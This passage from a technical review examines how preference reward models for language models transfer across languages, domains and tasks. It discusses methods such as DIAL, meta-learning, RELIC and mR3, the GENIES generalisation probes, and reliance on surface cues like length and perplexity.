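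CodeScaler's accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 4.8 to 7.0 points on comparisons where style favours the worse response, but changed by between −1.1 and +0.8 points where style favours the better one. Training on programs that either work or fail may therefore have weakened SkyworkRM's preference for impressive-looking answers, which would help in any subject. A control model given the same amount of extra training on carefully checked chat pairs would show whether code has any special value here.

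CodeScaler still has some preference for length. Its top-ranked programs were on average 28% longer when they were wrong than when they were right. Some of this difference could arise because harder problems need longer programs and also lead to more mistakes. But in one example, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong program of 661 characters for the same problem scored 7.53.

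Zhu and colleagues also used SkyworkRM-8B, a general reward model, to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding with reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's average on four coding benchmarks rose from 25.0% to 29.3%, compared with 38.6% when trained with CodeScaler and 37.0% with rewards based on running tests. Part of the gap came from safeguards against malformed code in CodeScaler's training. With the same safeguards, SkyworkRM reached about 32.0%. The two reward models differ by only 3.3 points on RM-Bench's code section, so accuracy was again a poor predictor of the resulting policy's performance.

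### When people want something different

In all of these experiments, what made a response good was much the same in the source and the target. The news summaries had to meet the same criteria as the Reddit summaries, and the mathematics, code and law answers had to be correct. Even RM-Bench's chat section mostly tests whether a reward model detects small errors. Its safety section differs most from judging whether code works, because the better response may be a refusal. CodeScaler's training changed accuracy on that section by no more than 0.2 points.

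More knowledge in the backbone can't make up for a change in what people want. Suppose students rate answers from a mathematics tutor, and the resulting reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for each paragraph of explanation. A developer then uses it for a coding assistant whose users want only the program. It still ranks a correct program above an incorrect one with the same amount of explanation, so a benchmark of such pairs would show perfect transfer. But when two programs are both correct, it scores the one with more explanation higher, although these users would prefer the one with less.

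## Can training make a reward model transfer better?

Training can improve transfer, but the largest gains so far come from methods that use some labels from the target language or domain. When developers have only unlabelled target text, a method called DIAL raises ranking accuracy in another language by about 4 points. Other methods train on many languages or domains at once, or put worked examples in the prompt.

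### Making source and target look alike

David Wu and Sanjiban Choudhury proposed DIAL, short for Domain Invariant Alignment for Language, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. It trains a reward model on source preferences and at the same time changes the backbone so that source and target responses get similar representations. If English and Korean answers have nearly the same hidden states, a reward head that works on the English ones should also work on the Korean ones. (Hong and colleagues, by contrast, credit transfer to leaving the representations mostly unchanged.)

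The backbone has two heads, the usual linear reward head and a critic. The critic is a small neural network that also turns the hidden state h into one number, d(h). It estimates how far apart the source and target representations are.

The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Suppose hidden states were single numbers, with two English responses at 1 and 3 and two Korean ones at 5 and 7. Moving each English point up by 4 produces the Korean points, so the distance is 4.

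A critic can give the same number without moving any points. The critic is a function chosen to make its source average exceed its target average by as much as possible, with its slope kept between −1 and 1. Here d(h) = −h gives the largest difference, 4, because its averages are −2 on the source and −6 on the target. Without the limit on the slope, multiplying d by a constant could make the difference arbitrarily large.

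Each round of training has three steps:

1. With the backbone fixed, training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between its averages on source and target responses. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
2. With the critic fixed, training adjusts the backbone to narrow that gap.
3. Training adjusts the backbone and the reward head to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss on the source pairs.

The combined objective is

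min (backbone, reward head) max (critic): L_source + λ · [mean d(source) − mean d(target) − λ_gp · mean (‖∇d‖ − 1)²]

L_source is the preference loss, and λ sets the weight of the matching term relative to it. Wu and Choudhury used λ = 0.01 and updated the critic three times per round. Training can be unstable because the critic and the backbone have opposing objectives, so Wu and Choudhury had to lower the learning rate in some experiments.

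### The bound and the gap in its proof

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a theorem:

target error ≤ source error + 2K · L_σ · W₁

Error here is the average of σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), the probability that the scores assign to the wrong response. K is the most a score can change per unit of distance between two responses. L_σ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, 1/4, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between source and target. If the source error is 0.20, K is 1 and W₁ is 0.1, the target error should be at most 0.25. DIAL's preference loss is meant to reduce the first term on the right, and its matching reduces the second.

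However, the proof has a gap. The theorem's only assumption about the true reward function f is that it determines which response in each pair is preferred, in both source and target. The proof starts from an average over ordered pairs, then rewrites it as an average over single responses, each compared with another response to the same prompt. This step loses the order, so a response counts the same way whether it was preferred or rejected under f, and f plays no part in the rest of the argument.

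Using a single f for both domains isn't much of a restriction either. Its input is the whole text, so it could favour long answers in English and short ones in Korean. This difference would not affect W₁, which depends on where the responses lie, not on which ones people prefer. The earlier steps of the proof support a bound in which W₁ compares whole pairs with the preferred response marked, but measuring that distance would require target labels.

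### A perfect match that ranks every pair wrongly

Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is one number and the score is twice that number. The table shows two ways of matching Korean responses to English ones.

| Response | Correct match: hidden state | Score | Reversed match: hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, preferred | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| English, rejected | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
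| Korean, preferred | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Korean, rejected | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

In both cases the English and Korean responses occupy the same two points, so W₁ is 0. The English loss is 0.018 in both, so the training objective has the same value for each. By the theorem, the target error should be at most 0.018. With the reversed match, the target error is 0.982, and the reward model ranks every Korean pair wrongly.

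The pretrained backbone probably favours the correct match. Training moves the representations gradually, so the correct match is easier to reach if the better Korean answers start out closer to the better English ones than to the worse English ones. DIAL would then strengthen a similarity that already exists, and could do harm where none exists.

Matching can also go wrong when the proportion of good answers differs between languages. Suppose half of the English answers are good but 80% of the unlabelled Korean answers are. A perfect match has to place 50 of every 100 Korean answers among the bad English ones. Only 20 of those 100 are bad, so at least 30 good answers would be misplaced.

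Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the danger of reversal and illustrate it with an odd-one-out puzzle. In the source data, the answer is always a vegetable among fruits, and in the target data it is always a fruit among vegetables. Training could match the two sets even if the reward model learned to pick whatever is not a fruit, and it would then get every target puzzle wrong. They suggest using more varied target data.

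### How much DIAL gained

The experiments used Gemma-2b, a small Google model. To test transfer across languages, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated Reddit data into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The data came from forums for legal advice, science and simple explanations, and paired each question with a preferred and a less preferred answer. The table gives ranking accuracy (%) averaged over the three languages.

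| Training data | Legal advice | Science | Simple explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pairs | 61.3 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 62.1 |
| English pairs and next-word prediction on target text | 61.7 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| DIAL: English pairs and matching to target text | 67.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Target-language pairs | 67.3 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 65.9 |
| English and target-language pairs | 70.3 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |

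DIAL did better than plain transfer in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, and about as well as training on target-language labels. As a control, the reward models in the second row also learned from the unlabelled target text, by predicting its next words, but they did not improve. DIAL's improvement therefore seems to come from the matching rather than from extra exposure to the language.

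The conditions were favourable, though, because the unlabelled text was a translation of the same forum posts and so had the same topics and the same share of preferred answers as the source. A developer who gathered ordinary Korean text could count on neither. The target-trained models also learned from machine translations, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Reward models trained and tested on the original English posts averaged 72.7%, so either the translation or Gemma's weaker command of the other languages lowered the average by about 7 points.

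Two other tests kept the language the same. In one, the source was forum posts that a language model had rewritten in formal English, and the target was the original posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes. DIAL raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. In the other, Wu and Choudhury had ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Training with all the labels gave 99.9%.

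#### From short arguments to long essays

The results were much weaker when the task changed. The source data were graded fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, of up to about 100 words, and the target data were complete essays of 200 to 600 words. The correlation between the reward model's scores and the human grades (Pearson's r) rose from 0.516 with plain transfer to 0.577 with DIAL. With labelled complete essays it was 0.857, so DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap.

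Even that gain may not come from matching. Next-word prediction on the essays reached 0.567, as did a version that kept training the backbone to write the preferred source fragments. The differences between methods are within the variation between training runs. Both alternatives did slightly better than DIAL by rank correlation.

One possible reason is that a good essay needs qualities that a fragment doesn't have, such as arguments ordered so that they build on one another. Matching the representations of fragments and essays can't teach a reward model to value a quality that the source data has no labels for.

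#### The odd-one-out test

DIAL did help reward models avoid learning one kind of rule that doesn't transfer. The task was to find the odd one out among five foods, four from one category, such as desserts, and one from another. A reward model trained on puzzles with four desserts can succeed by learning to pick whatever isn't a dessert, but that rule is of little use when the four are fruits. Across 20 combinations of source and target category, plain transfer found the odd one out 31.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL raised this to 55.9% and did better in all 20 combinations.

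This is probably because "dessert" helps the critic distinguish the two sets of puzzles. Desserts make up four-fifths of the possible answers in dessert puzzles but about 5% in fruit puzzles, so training pushes the backbone to drop the feature. The feature "unlike the other four" applies to one answer in five in both sets, so it remains. By the same reasoning, matching would not remove a misleading cue that was equally common in source and target. For example, if English and Korean answers had the same range of lengths, DIAL might not remove a preference for long answers.

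#### Following a changing policy

A policy's responses change during reinforcement learning, so they gradually become a new target for the reward model. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in this setting with 227 questions that were either harmful or only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each round of PPO, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses, which they treated as unlabelled target data. The policy learned when to answer and when to refuse faster than it did with a fixed reward model, and it did better on held-out questions. The result is promising, but the question set is small and each question has a clear right choice.

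### Training over many domains

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks to prepare it for a new one. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) applies it to reward modeling across domains. The method needs prompts and example responses from the target domain, but no preference data.

The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a policy learns to imitate the example responses in one domain, with each response weighted in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for it. A smaller β makes differences in score matter more. The outer loop compares the probabilities the policy gives to preferred and rejected responses, and updates the reward model so that the next policy will order them better. The reward model thus learns to produce good policies in a range of domains, instead of learning to rank pairs directly.

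Jia tested this on the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, using 18 Reddit domains and holding out three at a time. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those Reddit users had preferred, and the policy won 66.9% of comparisons on average. Policies trained with PPO and an ordinary reward model won 60.3%, although that reward model had learned from the same training domains and the policy had the same kind of target examples. Policies trained with supervised fine-tuning alone won 55.1%. The meta-learned version was the best method in each of the 18 domains.

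That is a gain of 6.6 points over plain transfer, but the reward model may not account for all of it. The policies were also trained differently, since one imitated weighted human answers and the other used PPO. Using the ordinary reward model's scores to weight the human answers would separate the two effects.

### Adapting with 100 labelled pairs

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, considered a developer who can afford a small number of target labels. Their method looks for a starting point from which the reward model can learn a new language quickly. Training minimises

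average over languages of L(φ − α∇L(φ))

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters and L is the preference loss in one language. For each language, training takes a trial step of size α on some of the pairs, measures the loss on fresh pairs after that step, and adjusts the starting point to make this later loss smaller. The developer then continues training from there on the target pairs.

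Two simpler approaches served as baselines. One trained only on the target pairs. The other, multitask training, used the same source languages without the trial step and then adapted to the target in the same way. The table gives win rates (%) against an untrained policy, with 100 target pairs in each case. All the source languages were Romance languages, and the policy was a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters.

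| Target language | Target pairs only | Multitask | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| Catalan | 50.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Romanian | 60.3 | 63.4 | 85.2 |
| Arabic | 50.7 | 59.3 | 76.9 |
| Slovak | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| Indonesian | 48.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 |

The advertised gain of up to 33.4% is the difference between the first and last columns for Indonesian. Compared with multitask training, the gain ranges from 0.3 to 37.9 points, and it is under 2 points in French, Catalan and Slovak. Lin and colleagues did not test the source-trained reward models without any target labels, so the gain over plain transfer is unknown.

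There are also reasons to discount the large gains. Lin and colleagues used meta-learning for the policy's supervised fine-tuning as well as for the reward model, so the policy may have started out better. In Slovak, the meta-learned reward model was more accurate than the one trained only on target pairs, yet the resulting policy was hardly better. Reward models trained on the full target-language dataset judged the comparisons, with no human judges. The untrained policy was also a weak baseline. In one Romanian example from the paper, it replied in English, so a policy could have won many comparisons just by answering in the right language.

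The trial step matters less when there are more target labels. With 40,000 pairs, multitask training beat meta-learning in French, 74.9% to 72.3%, though meta-learning still led by 2 to 4 points in Romanian and Catalan.

The choice of source languages seems to matter little. In one version of their experiment, which trained policies with DPO instead of using reward models, Lin and colleagues adapted to French from three groups of four languages. The group with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi did as well as a group of Romance languages. This is consistent with the work of Wu and colleagues, who did not find that grammatical similarity predicted transfer.

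### Putting examples in front of the reward model

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) left the reward model unchanged and placed worked examples before each response in its input. The paper studied Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with little data. In most of them, plain transfer had almost completely failed, with two reward models built on Llama ranking translated pairs only slightly better than chance.

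A separate model, called a retriever, selects the examples from better-resourced languages such as Hindi and Bengali. To train it, Ghosal and colleagues used target-language responses labelled good or bad. For each response, they took the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones from a related language, and paired them in every possible way. The reward model then scored the response given each pair. The retriever learned to select the pair that produced the highest score for a good response and the lowest score for a bad one.

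The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over both reward models and three datasets about safety, helpfulness and factual answers. The middle column shows an earlier method that trains a retriever to find relevant examples without contrasting good and bad ones.

| Language | No examples | Relevant examples | Relic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 52.6 | 57.1 | 63.5 |
| Santali | 52.0 | 53.9 | 64.9 |
| Manipuri | 51.2 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
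| Odia | 54.9 | 61.0 | 68.7 |

Relic's average gain over plain transfer is about 12 points. On the safety data, Ghosal and colleagues tested its two components separately with the larger reward model. Contrasting good and bad examples raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 64.3%. Adding examples from related languages to the earlier method instead raised it to 64.1%, and using both components raised it to 68.1%.

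It is less clear that the reward model's own judgment improved. At test time, the retriever selects different examples for the two responses in a pair. It was trained on labelled target responses to find examples that raise the scores of good responses and lower those of bad ones. If the retriever could distinguish good Santali answers from bad ones, it could produce the right ranking through its choice of examples, even if the reward model couldn't evaluate Santali at all. Comparing the system with a simple classifier trained on the same labels would show how much the reward model adds, but the baselines don't include one.

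### A judge for 72 languages

If a reward model is trained on enough languages, a developer might not need any data in the target language. *mR3* tests this idea with judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The judges are Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning that the judges learned from. It judged each example three times, once with the instructions and reasoning in English, once with only the reasoning in English, and once with both in the target language. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. This made the languages easy to compare, but it also removed the cases where judging in the target language had failed, and those cases may matter most for transfer.

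The trained mR3 judges did better on multilingual benchmarks than GPT-OSS-120B, though they are up to nine times smaller. English remained the best language for both instructions and reasoning, but training on other languages improved the judges' reasoning in those languages and in languages absent from the training set. Twenty annotators working in 12 languages often preferred mR3's reasoning to that of existing reward models, including in some of the unseen languages. However, people may prefer an explanation even when its verdict is no more accurate, and the Qwen3 models mR3 was built on may have learned some of the unseen languages in pretraining.

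The gain over plain transfer is hard to isolate. Before any of this training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already ranked 86.6% of M-RewardBench's pairs correctly, and the English-trained Skywork reward model of the same size reached 88.2%. R3, one of the baselines, is an English-only reasoning judge trained on at most 14,000 examples, so it differs from mR3 in the amount of data as well as the number of languages. Training another judge on 100,000 English examples from the same sources would show what the other languages add.

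## Does the reward model carry over a judgment of quality or a surface cue?

A transferred reward model usually carries over both some judgment of quality and some surface cues, and we can't tell how much of each from its ranking accuracy. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 75% of English pairs and 75% of Korean pairs. A reward model that measured only length would score 75% in both languages, and so would one that judged quality but misranked a quarter of the pairs. However, a policy trained with the first model would learn to pad its answers.

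Comparing a reward model with a length rule, or predicting its scores from a bag of words, tests for one cue at a time. A broader approach is to build test sets that separate features that usually occur together.

### The GENIES experiments

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* with 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. They trained their main reward model from LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model's fixed weights. LLaMA-30B is far weaker than current models, so the accuracies are now mostly of historical interest.

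Some of the shifts are simply large, going from one subject to another, from easy problems to hard ones, from poor responses to good ones, or from English to Spanish. The others are probes for particular mistakes. In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also correct, helpful and unsurprising. In a probe, following the instruction conflicts with one of these other qualities. For example, one question forbids capital letters and asks for an animal that barks, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward model should still score the lowercase answer higher.

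ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the datasets. A student checked samples from seven of them and agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average.

### Measuring what a reward model could have done

A reward model can fail on Spanish because its preference training didn't carry over, or because its backbone never learned much Spanish. To separate these causes, Clymer and colleagues defined elicitation:

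elicitation = S / T

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. T, the target-tuned capability, is the accuracy the same backbone reaches after training on up to 650 target examples with the best available method. If the target data contains a giveaway, such as a phrase that always appears with the right answer, T is measured on a cleaned version.

Training on Python programming problems gave 84% accuracy on US history questions (the paper reports 90% elsewhere). The elicitation was 87%, which implies that T was about 97%. Guessing would give an elicitation of about 52%, so the 87% is less impressive than it looks. The Python-trained model achieved just under three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

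T can also be too high. A small LLaMA model reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles after training on them, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that it learned a new procedure for solving them. Low elicitation on such puzzles may therefore mean that the backbone lacked the skill before that training.

### Good transfer that fails the probes

The reward models also generalized well across several other large shifts. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language, and training on easy visual-pattern puzzles gave 75% on much harder ones. These results are consistent with the reward models having learned to judge whether a response follows its instruction.

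The probes suggest otherwise. The table shows accuracy (%) for reward models trained on a single subject. The fourth column shows accuracy for a rule that always picks the response to which the untrained backbone assigns the higher probability.

| Training data | Probe | Reward model | More probable response | Target-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
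| Python | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Pattern puzzles | Temptation to repeat a user's mistake | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

LoRA training beat guessing by an average of 31% of target-tuned capability across all the large shifts, but by only 1% across all the probes. Results varied widely between probes, with the same training data giving 13.2% on one and 94.4% on another.

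Not all of these failures involve surface cues. A reward model that scores the helpful answer higher when the user asked for an unhelpful one may be judging helpfulness quite well. Helpfulness is the wrong concept for that request, but it is more than a surface cue, and nothing in the history questions would have taught the model a different one. A developer who wants to reuse a reward model for ordinary chat in Korean can probably tolerate that error. The trick questions are more worrying, because there the reward model consistently picked wrong answers.

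The clearest case of a surface cue is length. In one training set the preferred response was always the shorter one, and in its test set it was always the longer one. The reported scores imply that the fine-tuned model's test accuracy was close to zero. The model still relied on length when target examples made up 10% of the training data. By contrast, on the probe about repeating a user's mistake, replacing six of 650 training examples with target examples changed the result dramatically.

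#### From English to Spanish

One of the shifts trained on general English instructions and exam questions, then tested on Spanish responses. For this shift Clymer and colleagues give exact figures only for differential elicitation:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Z is the accuracy of the rule that picks the more probable response. Differential elicitation was 0.15 for the fine-tuned reward model and −0.21 for random guessing. Guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, so subtracting one from the other gives

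(S − 0.5) / T = 0.36, or S = 0.5 + 0.36 T

T can't exceed 1, so the reward model ranked at most 86% of the Spanish pairs correctly, and the untrained rule of picking the more probable response ranked at most 71% correctly. The reward model did clearly better, but the rule achieved more than half of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

### Could transfer come from favouring probable text?

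The rule picks the response with the lower perplexity and needs no preference training. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability of a response's tokens, so a response whose tokens each have probability 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the rule works because incompetent responses tend to be harder to predict.

If reward models had learned to use perplexity as a cue, they would appear to transfer to any language or subject in which better responses are more predictable. Clymer and colleagues found several signs that reward models use this cue. Across the shifts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy correlated with the perplexity rule's accuracy (r = 0.7) and hardly at all with target-tuned capability. The fine-tuned model picked the same response as the rule in 70% of target pairs, but the correct response in only 66%. The overlap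 between the model's mistakes and the rule's grew with model size.

Two unrelated scorers that were each right 66% of the time would agree on about 55% of pairs by chance (0.66² + 0.34²). The 70% agreement is well above that.

Two further checks count against perplexity as the learned cue. The rule worked better on some source datasets than on others, and a reward model should rely on perplexity more after training on a source where it works well, but this tendency was weak (r = 0.2). Clymer and colleagues then trained on sources where the preferred response was usually the less probable one. A model relying on perplexity should have learned to favour improbable text, making the correlation negative, but the correlation disappeared instead. They caution that many of these sources were narrow, with the same few words in most of the preferred responses, so the reward model could have learned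 those words and ignored perplexity.

They suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that are common in the pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. Text with these features also tends to have low perplexity, which would explain the overlap. They consider their evidence for this weak.

*MASPRM* (2025), a more recent experiment, compares a transferred reward model directly with probability. It trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models to guide a search through the reasoning of small Qwen agents. Searches guided by a reward model trained on a related dataset scored on average 5.8 points lower than those guided by one trained on the target dataset, but 7.6 points higher than those guided by the policy's own probabilities. The advantage over probability was 5.4 to 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.3 to 8.6 points in knowledge and reading.

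So the transferred scores contained information that the policy's probabilities didn't. However, the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and probabilities from a 7-billion-parameter backbone might have been a stronger baseline. The source and target were also similar (for example, two sets of mathematics problems).

### Reading the preference from the activations

Fine-tuning adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels, and any feature that matches the labels can produce that fit. Clymer and colleagues therefore also tried methods that search the backbone's existing representations for a suitable concept.

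The most successful method was Mass Mean Shift. It averages the backbone's activations over preferred responses and over rejected ones, then subtracts the rejected average from the preferred one. The resulting direction should point from worse responses to better ones. To judge a new pair, the method subtracts the second response's activations from the first's, and picks the first response if the difference points roughly the same way as the stored direction. The experiment used the 48 attention heads (small components of the model) whose outputs best predicted the source labels.

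Clymer's team compared the methods on the 15 hardest and most varied shifts, which make up the GENIES benchmark. The last column gives accuracy when the training data and the held-out pairs came from the same benchmark datasets.

| Method | Average differential elicitation | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 86% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 94% |
| Picking the more probable response | 0% | 55% |
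| Random guessing | −1% | 50% |
| Matching target-tuned capability | 48% | – |

Mass Mean Shift transferred better than fine-tuning although it was less accurate without a shift. One reason may be that it can only use a direction the backbone already has, whereas fine-tuning can adapt to accidents of the training data. But it still achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. (The averages of the paper's shift-by-shift results are somewhat higher, about 15% for Mass Mean Shift and 8% for LoRA, with the same order.)

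Much of Mass Mean Shift's advantage over fine-tuning came from the length test. After training on pairs in which the shorter response was better, it correctly ranked roughly 60% of pairs in which the longer response was better, while fine-tuning ranked almost none correctly. On the Spanish responses, the two methods were nearly equal, with differential elicitations of 0.16 and 0.15.

On 6 of the 15 shifts, Mass Mean Shift did no better than guessing or only slightly better. Judging by the shift-by-shift results, these included common misconceptions, rewards for disobeying, and requests for wrong answers, where its accuracy was about 8%. It also did worse than guessing when the training pairs contrasted poor responses with worse ones and the test pairs contrasted good responses with better ones, so the direction it found was hardly a general measure of quality. Another of the six required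 predicting which of two Reddit comments got more votes. The student agreed with only 61% of those labels, so noisy labels may explain that failure.

*SteerRM* (2026) aims to reduce reward-model biases with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many separate features. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B also worked on a Skywork reward model, and one of the two sets of autoencoders tested barely changed the reward model's scores. If a base-model feature tracks a known cue, a developer may therefore be able to find and suppress it in the reward model.

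### Reward models that hardly needed the image

Reward models that judge answers about images are unusually easy to test for reliance on surface cues, because one can remove the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets of image questions, using InternVL2-8B as the backbone. All three datasets were meant to favour faithful and helpful answers, but they were collected in different ways.

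The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. When the researchers removed the images from the test pairs, accuracy within the training dataset fell by only 2.8 points, so the models could usually tell which description of a picture was better without seeing the picture.

A reward model trained on the POVID dataset scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% on another dataset. POVID's makers produced the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones, and many of these details had nothing to do with the question. The model could have learned to associate irrelevant description with bad answers, which would partly explain the gap.

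Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that preferred and rejected answers were equally often the longer one. Reward models trained without images lost only a little accuracy, so length was not the main problem. The balanced sets still contained other cues that were harder to name.

#### Separating the pairs where the shortcut fails

To measure how much the cues mattered on unfamiliar test sets, the researchers trained a second reward model on the same preferences without images. They split each test set into pairs that this model ranked correctly and pairs that it ranked wrongly. The ordinary reward model, which had access to the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the model without images ranked wrongly.

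That gap probably overstates the effect of text-only cues. The second group also contains pairs that are difficult or mislabelled, on which any reward model would do worse. Training that discouraged the cues provides better evidence. Li and colleagues weighted the loss on each training pair by

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

where L_text is the loss of the model without images and L_full the loss of the model with them. If L_full is 0.5, a pair that the text-only model finds easy (L_text = 0.1) gets a weight of 0.17, and one that it gets wrong (L_text = 2) gets 0.8. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that seem to require the image.

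Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The original model had therefore learned considerably less transferable judgment, and was only about one point more accurate on the dataset it was trained on.

The difference also mattered for choosing responses. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, with GPT-4o as judge. The score fell to 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset picked the best of 64 responses, and rose to 44.5 when the reweighted version picked.

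The same method could work between languages with a different reduced model. For example, to check whether an English reward model ignores the question, one could train a second model on the responses alone and compare the two on Korean pairs that the second model gets wrong.

### When the best response depends on the request

A fixed surface cue cannot identify the best response if every response is the best one for some prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle. Each of its 1,097 items has four acceptable responses to the same task, written by language models in styles that clearly differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response has a prompt that it suits best. In an item on the definition of armed robbery, a short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with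 a request for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

Suppose a reward model always gives its highest score to the same kind of response, such as the longest, whatever the prompt. It picks the same response for all four prompts and is right once, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25%. In any comparison of two responses, it is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%. Accuracy above these levels must depend on the match between prompt and response.

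Zhou and Li tested 24 evaluators, including reward models with a reward head, prompted language models, and DPO-trained policies. They wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and measured consistency, the share of cases in which all three wordings gave the same ranking of the four responses. The table shows results in percent.

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
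| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| A fixed preference | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |

The best result, 49.27%, is nearly twice the score a fixed preference would get, so these evaluators respond to what the user asked for. But the same Skywork model ranked 88.2% of M-RewardBench's pairs correctly. It is much better at separating good responses from bad ones than at identifying which acceptable response a particular user wants.

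The last row also shows why consistency means little without accuracy. Two DPO-trained policies were about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 55.9% and 58.8%, but picked the best response only 30 to 31% of the time. Their rankings were stable largely because they depended little on the prompt.

Even a high score on the benchmark wouldn't rule out every surface cue. A language model wrote each prompt after seeing all four responses, so a formal prompt may share words or tone with the formal response, and a reward model could pick the right response from that overlap alone. The benchmark is also entirely in English and has no prompts from real users.

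### Tests that separate the two readings

Whether a reward model judges quality or relies on a surface cue is often a matter of how much weight it gives each. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 unit of quality q, and the cue c favours either response by 1 unit or favours neither. The table shows the better response's score minus the other's under four possible reward functions.

| Reward function | Cue favours the better response | Cue is equal | Cue favours the worse response |
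|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q + 0.5c | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5q + c | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −1 |

All four functions rank the pairs in the first column correctly. Pairs matched on the cue, in the second column, expose a reward model that measures only the cue, but they can't distinguish the second function from the third. Distinguishing those two requires pairs that reverse the cue. GENIES did this with length, and DIAL did it with food categories in its odd-one-out puzzles.

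Matching and reversal require the researcher to think of the cue first. Paraphrasing takes less foresight because it changes many features of the wording at once while keeping the content the same. The implicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment failed on reworded answers. But a good paraphrase must also leave quality unchanged. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Random words can make a good response worse, so part of that drop may be justified. A paraphrase that keeps the length and tone of the original also can't reveal a reliance on either.

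Transfer between languages is easier to assess when accuracy is measured separately on pairs where a surface cue favours the better response and pairs where it favours the worse one. Suppose that the better response is the longer one in 75% of pairs. An English reward model ranks 90% of those pairs correctly in English and 88% in Korean. On the remaining pairs, where the better response is shorter, its accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, which is little better than guessing. Its overall accuracy falls only from 87.5% to about 80%, which understates the loss on those pairs.

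## What inside the model could make a preference carry over?

The most likely explanation for transfer between languages is that the backbone already represents the difference between a better and a worse response similarly across languages. A reward head fitted to that difference in English would then also work in Korean. There is good evidence that multilingual models share concepts between languages, but nobody appears to have looked inside a reward model to see whether they share preferences too.

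### One direction in two languages

Subtracting the hidden state of the worse response in a pair from that of the better one gives a vector d that points from worse to better. The difference between the two scores, called the margin, is w · d, where w is the reward head's weight vector. The hypothesis is that the average d points in a similar direction in every language the backbone handles well.

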